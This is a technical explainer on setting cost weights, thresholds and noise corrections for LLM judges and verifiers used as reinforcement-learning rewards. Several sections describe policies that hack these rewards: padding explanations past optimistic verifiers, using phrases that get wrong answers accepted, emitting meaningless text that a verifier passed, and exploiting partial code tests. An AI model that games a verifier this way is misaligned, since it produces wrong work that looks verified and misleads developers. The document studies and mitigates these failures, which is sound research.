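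*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives a theoretical reason. If a model can separate the two classes perfectly, training converges to the same boundary for any weights, and the weights change only how fast it gets there. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on CIFAR-10, although a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) preserved some of the effect. A developer who fine-tunes a large judge with $w = 4$ needs to measure its operating point on new outputs, because the judge may end up no stricter than an unweighted one.

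### Judges that learn to write a verdict

A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1 and makes a poor score. This makes the threshold hard to adjust after training, so there is more reason to build the cost ratio into training.

Such judges often learn by reinforcement themselves. The usual reward treats both errors alike. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), which trained a judge to compare two answers, a verdict earned 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, used an asymmetric reward for a judge that marks answers True or False:

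| Judge's verdict | Equal treatment | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| False rejection | 0 | −0.3 |
| False acceptance | 0 | −0.8 |
| Wrong format | 0 | −1 |

Suppose that the judge's reasoning leaves it with a 55% chance that an answer is correct. Under equal treatment, accepting earns 0.55 on average and rejecting 0.45, so it learns to accept. Under the asymmetric reward, accepting earns 0.55 − 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.19 and rejecting earns 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.29, so it learns to reject. If a false rejection costs $a$ points and a false acceptance costs $b$, accepting pays when

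$$p \ge \frac{1+b}{2+a+b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, the threshold is 1.8/3.1 ≈ 0.58. This is only slightly stricter than 0.5, even though the penalty for false acceptance, $b$, is 2.7 times the penalty for false rejection, $a$. A wrong verdict also forfeits the reward of 1 for a right one, so the total loss from a false acceptance is only 1.8/1.3 ≈ 1.4 times the loss from a false rejection. To reach a threshold of 0.8 without changing $a$, the developer would have to raise $b$ to 4.2.

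A penalty that large is risky early in training, because a judge that can't yet tell correct answers from incorrect ones would do best to reject everything. If all its sampled verdicts on an answer are then "False", it gets no signal that would teach it to accept good answers.

Group normalisation can also cancel the asymmetry completely. Suppose the judge writes eight verdicts on one incorrect answer, and two of them accept it. Each false acceptance gets a reward of −0.8, and each correct rejection gets 1. After normalisation, their advantages are −1.73 and +0.58. A penalty of 0.3 or 4.2 would give the same advantages. All eight verdicts concern the same answer, so the group contains only one kind of error, and normalisation removes the effect of the penalty's size.

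The asymmetry remains if the group includes verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers. For example, if a group has eight verdicts on a correct answer and eight on an incorrect one, with two mistakes on each, false rejections get about −1.34, false acceptances about −2.07 and right verdicts about +0.57. Skipping the division by the standard deviation also preserves the asymmetry.

Li and colleagues say they normalise rewards "at the prompt level". This largely cancels their penalties if a prompt is a request to check one candidate answer, but not if it is a maths problem with several candidates. In the first case, a small effect remains when some verdicts have the wrong format.

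The choice of training examples can bias a generative judge as well. *Heimdall* (2025) trained one to end its reasoning with a 1 or a 0, and left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Including those problems might have taught the judge to accept solutions to easy problems and reject solutions to hard ones without checking.

A developer can also make a trained judge stricter by requiring it to accept an answer several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a mathematical proof only if all eight independent checks accept it, because a single check often misses a subtle flaw. If each check accepted 95% of correct proofs and 50% of incorrect ones, and the errors were independent, the combined judge would accept 66% of correct proofs and 0.4% of incorrect ones. Unlike an asymmetric reward, this rule can be changed without retraining the judge.

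### Does the asymmetric reward train a better policy?

Li and colleagues compared their asymmetric reward with a symmetric one while training a model on maths problems without labelled answers. The model both solves the problems and checks the solutions. It samples many answers to each problem and treats the most common one as provisionally correct.

The use of the verifier depends on how many of the sampled answers agree:

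- If at least 60% agree, the majority answer is used to train both the solver and the verifier.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks up to five candidate answers, eight times each. The training label is the most common candidate that more than half of its checks accepted. If none qualifies, the problem is skipped.
- In between, the majority answer is used without any checking.

A false acceptance on a hard problem can give the solver a wrong answer to learn from, so the verifier's reward penalises it more heavily.

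The paper's "false positive ratio" stayed high with the symmetric reward and fell to about 0.6 with the asymmetric one. The paper doesn't define this ratio, but it more plausibly means the share of the verifier's mistakes that are false acceptances than the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. Under the second reading, 0.6 would be a very poor result and hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the verifier's overall error rate became negligible.

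On that reading, the fall doesn't show that the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers. A verifier that makes 60 false acceptances and 20 false rejections has a ratio of 0.75. If it makes 20 more false rejections and still 60 false acceptances, the ratio falls to 0.6.

The comparison measured only the verifier. Li and colleagues say that the stricter verifier protected the solver from bad updates, but they don't report how well the solver did under each reward. In another experiment, when they stopped updating the verifier during training, the solver's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 9.8% instead of 18.2%. This shows that updating the verifier helped, but a symmetric reward could have produced the same two scores.

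No published experiment seems to have trained judges with different cost weights and compared the policies they produce. Such an experiment would need at least three judges: one trained with equal weights, one trained with a weight of 4 on false acceptances, and the first judge with its threshold raised to 0.8. If the last two produced equally good policies, the benefit would come from strictness alone, and the developer could skip the weighted training.

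### Verifiers that score too high or too low

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did measure policies in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, but they changed the verifier instead of a cost weight. Their policies explained why a set of access-control rules would allow or block a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision.

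The true reward was the F1 score of the features an explanation cited, with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. A policy therefore lost reward for missing a relevant feature or citing an irrelevant one. The researchers created flawed verifiers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each for 150 steps, using the exact verifier to track the true score during training. They call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low.

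The model started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used for training | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations (recall only) | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | Optimistic | 0.714 |
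| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one missing | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | Slightly pessimistic | 0.865 |

The first two optimistic verifiers didn't penalise irrelevant citations, and the policies learned to pad their explanations. In one run the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. With the verifier that checked only the decision, 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal because nearly every explanation stated the right decision.

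Arunkumar and colleagues compared the damage with each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. After allowing for steps with no signal, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as pessimistic ones. They advise developers to "bias pessimistic when forced to choose".

The experiment gives only limited support for that advice. Pessimistic verifiers could do as much total damage: the policy trained with 30% misreading ended at 0.641, level with the worst of the padded runs. The optimistic and pessimistic verifiers also made different kinds of errors. Two of the optimistic ones had a loophole the policy could exploit, whereas the pessimistic ones mostly made random mistakes or ranked explanations nearly correctly. No verifier was tested in both an optimistic and a pessimistic version, so exploitability rather than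 optimism could explain the difference.

A uniform bias wouldn't matter here because the rewards were graded, and such a shift cancels out within a group. This is why the verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm, even though its scores were more than 0.3 too low. With a pass/fail reward, the same shift would turn some passes into fails, so the result doesn't directly apply to setting thresholds.

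The recall-only verifier is a closer comparison to penalising false acceptance. It lacked the true reward's penalty for irrelevant citations, and the policy trained with it scored 0.692, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. Restoring that penalty would make the verifier better at telling good explanations from padded ones, which a heavier weight on a fixed set of scores can't do.

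None of the policies was larger than 4 billion parameters, and all the main runs used one type of task. Several verifiers were run only once in the original experiment, including the recall-only one, the language model and two of the three levels of misreading. The evidence is stronger for the sufficiency verifier, the first optimistic one in the table. In ten further runs with different software and two models, it always lowered the true score, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. In these runs, optimism multiplied the damage by 3.2, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

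### Retraining a judge on its false acceptances

A developer can also collect incorrect outputs that the judge accepted, label them as incorrect and train the judge on them. If the judge learns to recognise their errors, its ROC curve improves, rather than its operating point only moving along the old curve.

In the earlier example, a phrase appears in 5% of incorrect outputs and gets them past the lenient judge 95% of the time. Retraining might teach the judge to treat these outputs like other incorrect ones, 16% of which pass. The false acceptance rate would then fall from 20% to 16%, with recall still at 90%. Raising the threshold to reach the same false acceptance rate would reduce recall to about 86%, if the old curve is straight between the lenient and strict points, and the phrase might still work at the higher threshold.

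Studies of this approach generally report better policies. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for poor responses that a reward model scored highly and added them to its training data. Policies trained with the new model improved more, and their training was more stable. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, penalised a reward model whenever a meaningless change to a text raised its score, and found less reward hacking in the policies trained with it. Both studies used reward models that rank responses, so neither shows how a pass/fail judge would perform at a given threshold.

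The protection is incomplete. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of manipulation often left a model open to others, and that combining several kinds worked better. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge on triggers that had fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused. But a new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time. Finding such examples can also take a lot of computing power. The method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* used about three times as much as standard training. It relies on disagreement among several reward models, so it can miss a bad response that fools them all.

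Hong and colleagues kept retraining their judge while the policy was learning. At each step they took an answer that a rule-based checker had accepted, had a language model turn it into an incorrect one, and trained the judge to score the original higher. On one test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, which made it a good source of correct examples. It would have been a harsh judge, however, because it accepted only 63% of all correct answers.

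The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 58% to below 52% at around step 120 with a fixed judge, but reached 58.05% with the updated judge. The incorrect examples were altered versions of correct answers, not mistakes that the judge had accepted, so the result is stronger evidence for updating the judge than for any particular choice of examples.

These updates compared pairs of answers, so the general level of the scores can drift. A developer who uses a pass/fail threshold would have to set it again after each update.

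Better results on a fixed test don't guarantee that a retrained judge is safe to use as a reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a fine-tuned verifier that did well on such a test but failed when used as a training reward, because the policy learned to produce single characters and long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. Retraining has to cover outputs the policy can produce during training, including ones no ordinary test set would contain.

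The new examples can also make the judge reject correct outputs. If every training output with a certain phrase is incorrect, the judge may learn to reject any output that contains the phrase. A developer can reduce this risk by including correct outputs with the same phrase, and by measuring recall on them before using the new judge.

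## Weighting acceptances and rejections in the policy's update

With GRPO, giving every failed output a reward of −5 instead of 0 has no effect, so a developer who can't improve the judge can't use this change to make the policy more careful.

### Changes that cancel

Take a group of eight outputs in which two pass:

| Rewards for pass and fail | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
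|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 and −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| 1 and −5 | −3.5 | 2.598 | +1.73 and −0.58 | +4.5 and −1.5 |

The harsher penalty makes both the gap between the two rewards and their standard deviation six times as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so any two rewards give the same advantages as long as a pass earns more than a fail. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so every advantage becomes six times as large. This is like raising the learning rate sixfold and making any penalty for moving away from the starting model six times weaker in comparison.

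The penalty $\lambda$ for an incorrect output also cancels if the judge gives probabilities and the developer uses the reward $P - \lambda(1-P)$, where $P$ is the judge's probability that the output is correct. This reward equals $(1+\lambda)P - \lambda$, a straight line in $P$. Suppose the judge scores eight outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 4$, the output that scored 0.6 gets a reward of −1. Its advantage is still +0.57, the same as with the plain score. The update therefore encourages this output despite its negative reward, because the reward is above the group's average.

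The penalty does matter if the reward has another part that doesn't scale with it, such as a fixed deduction for bad formatting. The penalty then changes how much correctness counts relative to formatting.

None of these rewards can single out false acceptances, because the judge gives the same verdict to every output it passes, correct or not. If the developer halves the credit for a pass, correct and incorrect passes both lose half. Treating them differently requires information from outside the judge, such as the audits that Moya and colleagues used.

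### A cut or a third outcome

A threshold does change the advantages, because it is a nonlinear function of the score. With a cut at 0.8, two of the eight outputs above pass, and the advantage of the output that scored 0.6 falls from +0.57 to −0.58.

The developer can also let the policy abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common reward of this kind, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an incorrect answer. If the policy's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is better than abstaining when

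$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%. The formula has the same form as the judge's cost rule, but here it applies to the policy's decision to answer. The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects an earlier preprint whose prompt combined a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points instead of 3.

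Group normalisation doesn't cancel $\lambda$ here, because there are three rewards and $\lambda$ changes their relative spacing. Suppose two of eight outputs are correct, three are incorrect and three abstain. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 increases the advantage of abstaining from +0.16 to +0.58 and reduces the advantage of a correct answer from +1.44 to +1.04.

Only the spacing between the rewards matters, so rewards with different values can be equivalent. Yue and Vance gave 1 for a pass, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a fail, which sets the threshold at 50%, as $\lambda = 1$ does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses $1-\tau$, 0 and $-\tau$ for the same outcomes, where $\tau$ is the threshold. It points out that the incentive doesn't guarantee that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

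The formula also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. With an imperfect judge, an answer passes with probability $\text{FPR} + Jp$, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{1}{J}\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} - \text{FPR}\right)$$

The table applies this to the imaginary judge, assuming random errors.

| Penalty λ | Intended threshold | Actual threshold, lenient judge | Actual threshold, strict judge |
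|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 71% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | Never worth answering |
| 4 | 80% | 86% | Never worth answering |

The strict judge passes only 70% of correct answers, so at a penalty of 3 even a policy that is certain of its answer loses points on average and learns to always abstain. A strict judge and a large penalty both discourage answering, so a developer who combines them must keep the penalty below 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 for answering to have a positive expected reward.

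Training can also end in constant abstention because, once every output in a group abstains, all the rewards are 0 and the group provides no signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of this collapse, which several teams had seen in practice. Its remedy resembles a method that rewards correctness and scores the policy's reported confidence.

A fixed penalty also treats easy and hard questions alike. *TIAR* (2026) proposes basing the reward for abstaining on the share of sampled attempts that succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

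Abstention mainly reduces the mistakes that the judge rejects. A false acceptance still receives a reward of 1, so if the policy has learned a phrase that makes the judge accept wrong answers, it gets more reward by using the phrase than by abstaining.

### Separate weights for passes and fails

A third option is to weight passes and fails differently after calculating the advantages. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives fails more weight than passes. If a developer multiplies positive advantages by 0.1, the two passes in the group of eight get +0.17 each and the six fails still get −0.58. The advantages no longer sum to zero, so the update mostly pushes the policy away from the responses it sampled.

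For a small, unclipped step on one prompt, weighting passes and fails differently changes the size of the average update but not its direction. Suppose that every pass gets a coefficient of $a$ and every fail $-b$. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every output's coefficient has no effect on average. The average update is therefore $a+b$ times the update that raises the pass rate. Rewarding only passes ($a=1$, $b=0$) and penalising only fails ($a=0$, $b=1$) have the same average effect, because the probability taken from fails moves to passes, and some of it goes to false acceptances.

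For example, a policy might produce 20% correct passes, 10% false passes and 70% fails. If training cuts the fails to 40% and both kinds of pass grow in proportion, the policy produces 40% correct passes and 20% false ones. The share of false passes doubles even though training never rewarded a pass.

Rewarding passes and penalising fails have different effects in real training runs, which use small samples, clipping and several steps per batch. Rewarding a sampled pass makes that output more likely, so the policy can settle on a few answers. Penalising a sampled fail spreads its probability over the other outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* reports that learning from correct outputs alone improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced variety, which hurt results when the model had many attempts. Learning from incorrect outputs alone improved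 results at every number of attempts. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that negative samples preserved variety, but concluded that training needs both positive and negative samples.

The weights also change how much each prompt counts. If a prompt has pass rate $q$, multiplying positive advantages by 0.1 multiplies the prompt's average update by $0.1(1-q)+q$. This factor is 0.19 for a prompt with a 10% pass rate and 0.91 for one with a 90% pass rate. Discounting passes therefore reduces the influence of hard prompts, where passes are least trustworthy.

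### Corrections for known error rates

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can determine the weights. Cai and colleagues derived two such corrections. The backward correction replaces each verdict $r$ with an estimate of the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the lenient judge, the corrected reward is 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 for a pass and −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29 for a fail. Correct outputs, which pass 90% of the time, average exactly 1, and incorrect ones average 0. The developer needs to know both error rates to compute these rewards, which become very noisy when J is small. At a J of 0.1, a pass and a fail are 10 points apart.

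The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, FNR = 1 − TPR. It multiplies each output's contribution to the update by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if the output passes} \\ \text{FNR} - 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The lenient judge gives a pass a weight of +0.1 and a fail a weight of −0.9. On average, correct outputs get a weight of 0 and incorrect ones get −0.7, which is −J. The false acceptance rate affects only the size of the step, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. The fewer correct outputs the judge rejects, the less weight a pass gets, and with perfect recall the policy would learn only from fails.

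Both formulas are linear in the verdict, so the usual group normalisation would cancel the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update. The backward version subtracts the average of the other outputs in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. The forward version subtracts nothing by default.

For the same reason, neither correction changes the average direction of a small, unclipped step on one prompt. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average, but note that it matters with finite batches and clipping.

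### Appeals and their results

Cai and colleagues estimate the false rejection rate during training by having TinyV recheck a random 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections, a step they call appeals. Suppose the checker passes 400 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 600. If TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it rechecks, about 100 of the 600 are probably false. The estimated rate is 100/(100 + 400) = 20%, so passes get a weight of +0.2 and fails get −0.8. The researchers then smooth the estimate over successive updates.

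This calculation assumes that everything the checker passes is correct, which is nearly true of a strict rule but not of many AI judges. The lenient judge's false rejection rate is 10%, but even with a perfect second verifier, the method would estimate it at 8% when half of the outputs are correct and at only 2% when 5% are correct.

The next table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over six maths benchmarks.

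| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule plus appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Rule, appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

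The full method beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the plain rule for three of the four models. With eight attempts per problem, the full method did better than the plain rule for two models and slightly worse for the other two.

Cai and colleagues also added artificial errors. With random errors at a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20%, both corrections gave results close to those from error-free rewards. In a harder test, the false acceptance rate was 20% and the false rejection rate was 5% or 45%, depending on the format. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 17.6%, below its starting point. It ended at 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections also protected other abilities. Uncorrected errors cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%,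 while the forward correction left it at 74.2%.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the error rate. The forward correction also removes group normalisation, which may help by itself. When the researchers used false rejection rates between 10% and 30% in place of the true 20%, the results hardly changed. A rough estimate may therefore be enough for a developer, but the result also suggests that the form of the update may matter more than the estimate.

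### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula as the backward correction but keep GRPO's division by a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards would undo the correction. They instead estimate what the variance would have been with a perfect judge, by subtracting the part that the judge's errors add:

$$Z = \text{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

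Here $\bar r$ is the average corrected reward. For the lenient judge at a base rate of 50%, this gives 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, the variance under a perfect judge. Dividing by $\sqrt{Z}$ raises the gap between correct and incorrect outputs from 1.41 back to 2. In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies the advantages by $1/J$.

They estimated the error rates of two real reward models from 20% of the training data, about 1,500 examples, and then trained policies on GSM8K:

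| Policy and algorithm | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama-based | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama-based | 76.5% | 79.1% |

The correction helped every time, but another result makes the gains harder to interpret. In the GRPO experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the corrected rewards normalized by their own standard deviation. By their argument, this should be the same as no correction, yet the policy trained with the Llama-based model scored 72.8% this way and 76.5% without correction. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, chance alone can change a score by almost 4 points, which is more than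 the full correction gained with GRPO.

In Dr. GRPO, multiplying the advantages by $1/J$ has the same effect as a larger learning rate and a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model. With artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser. A simpler possibility is that the original settings were too cautious for this model, in which case a developer could get the same gain by tuning them.

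The correction helps less when the judge is very inaccurate. A reward model for code accepted 53% of incorrect programs and rejected 23% of correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

### Errors that a correction cannot remove

All these corrections apply the same error rates to every output. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on errors that depend on the question. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as the reference answers for maths problems. An earlier study had used the same data, but Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers that were right or couldn't be reliably called wrong.

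When half of the references were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even though it used the true error rates. Every method tested ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with clean references.

The result was similar with real errors in the data. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a data set for translating plain English into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Policies trained with the forward correction on the original questions were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than policies trained on the repaired ones. With ordinary GRPO, the gap was 5.7 to 12.1 points.

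The checker's J is negative on questions with a wrong reference, so the update points in the wrong direction on those questions. A correction based on the average J changes the size of the update but not its direction. In this experiment, only repairing the references helped.

An exploitable feature causes the same problem within a single prompt. In the earlier example, incorrect outputs with a certain phrase pass the lenient judge 95% of the time, and the policy still does best by using the phrase after either correction. With the backward correction, these incorrect outputs receive an average reward of (0.95 − 0.20)/0.70 ≈ 1.07, while correct outputs receive 1. With the forward correction, the incorrect outputs have an average weight of +0.05, compared with 0 for correct outputs.

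Cai and colleagues recognise this limit and show that the remaining bias depends on how strongly the judge's errors are linked to features that the policy controls. When the link is strong, they recommend improving the verifier as well. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false acceptance.

### Learning only from rejections

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents NOPO, a method that doesn't require estimating error rates. It suits checks whose rejections are nearly always right but whose passes are often wrong. Software tests are an example, since failing one means the program has a bug, but passing two doesn't prove the program is correct.

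They measured how one-sided several checks are. Each cell gives the figure for outputs from Qwen3-4B, then Qwen3-8B.

| Task and check | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Passed outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that the check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code), public tests | 100%, 100% | 65%, 67% | 88%, 83% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100%, 100% | 24%, 26% | 89%, 88% |
| CodeContests, public tests | 100%, 100% | 21%, 20% | 91%, 91% |
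| ZebraLogic (puzzles), format and allowed values | 100%, 100% | 73%, 78% | 35%, 56% |
| OlympiadBench (maths), the model checks its own work | 96%, 97% | 46%, 44% | 13%, 9% |

The code tests and puzzle checks never reject a correct output, because they test only conditions that every correct output meets. The puzzle check, for instance, does not use the clues. For the maths problems, the model was instructed to reject a solution only if it found a specific error that changed the answer.

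NOPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 outputs to a prompt, and the check passes or rejects each one.
2. Passed outputs get no direct reward.
3. Each rejected output becomes less likely. The push weakens once the output is rarer than it was under the original model.
4. The training code multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed.

The loss for a rejected output is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

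where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are its probabilities under the current and original models, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With this setting, the push falls to about half its initial strength when the output has become some 22,000 times rarer. That is less extreme than it sounds, because small changes to thousands of words multiply together.

Step 4 skips any group in which everything fails, because such a group doesn't show where the probability should go instead. The total push is strongest when half of the group passes. With 16 in the group, it is 8 × 0.5 = 4 for 8 passes and 1.75 for 2 or 14 passes. Removing Step 4 lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 52.1% to 49.4%.

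### What NOPO improves

With 16 attempts per problem, averaged over the five tasks, NOPO solved more problems than the alternatives:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE (passes count a tenth as much as fails) | 50.7% | 48.8% |
| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% |

The researchers tested these policies on the same problems they were trained on, although the training reward came only from the partial checks. NOPO's advantage carried over to new problems. Qwen3-4B solved 23.7% of problems from three other code benchmarks before training, 29.5% after training on CodeContests with NOPO, and 23.3% after training on it with GRPO.

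The number of attempts matters a great deal. These are Qwen3-4B's results on CodeContests:

| Training method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With one attempt, GRPO was more than 10 points ahead of NOPO. On LiveCodeBench it led by 4 points. A user who asks for one program would be better off with the GRPO policy, even though about a fifth of the passes at the start of its training were false. NOPO is better for a developer who can generate many programs and has a reliable way to pick the right one.

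GRPO's higher accuracy came with more exploitation of the tests. Before training, 20.7% of the programs that passed were wrong, and GRPO increased that share. Since its overall accuracy had also risen to 37%, its false acceptance rate must have grown from about 9% to more than 15%. With NOPO, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell to 16.6%. NOPO still raises the probability of some false passes, but in this experiment it didn't concentrate on them as GRPO did.

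The maths task is the closest to training with an AI judge, and NOPO gained almost nothing there, scoring 0.9 points above GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 below it with the larger one. The self-check caught at most 13% of wrong solutions, which left few rejections to learn from. Training mainly on rejections can also become unstable, with the policy's outputs growing increasingly random. Xu, He and colleagues watched for this and kept the last version of the policy saved before it happened.

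### Discounting passes or raising the threshold

A stricter threshold turns some false acceptances into rejections, so the policy learns to avoid them. Giving passes less weight leaves those false acceptances as passes, and they still become more likely whenever the policy moves away from rejected outputs.

Combining the two can backfire, because learning from rejections depends on the rejections being right. The table shows the share of the imaginary judge's rejected outputs that are incorrect.

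| Base rate | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% | 77% |
| 80% | 67% | 45% |

When 80% of the policy's outputs are correct, more than half of the outputs the strict judge rejects are correct. A developer who gives passes less weight should therefore use a lenient threshold, and should expect this weighting to work best while most of the policy's outputs are still wrong.

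A stricter threshold is the better answer to false acceptance if the judge gives a useful score and the wrong outputs it accepts score lower than most correct ones, because it removes the reward for those outputs. Discounting passes makes more sense when the check can't be made stricter, as with a fixed set of tests, or when variety matters more than accuracy on a single attempt. This preference is based on how the updates work, since Xu, He and colleagues didn't compare NOPO with a stricter judge. If wrong outputs already get the judge's top score, neither method removes the incentive to produce them.
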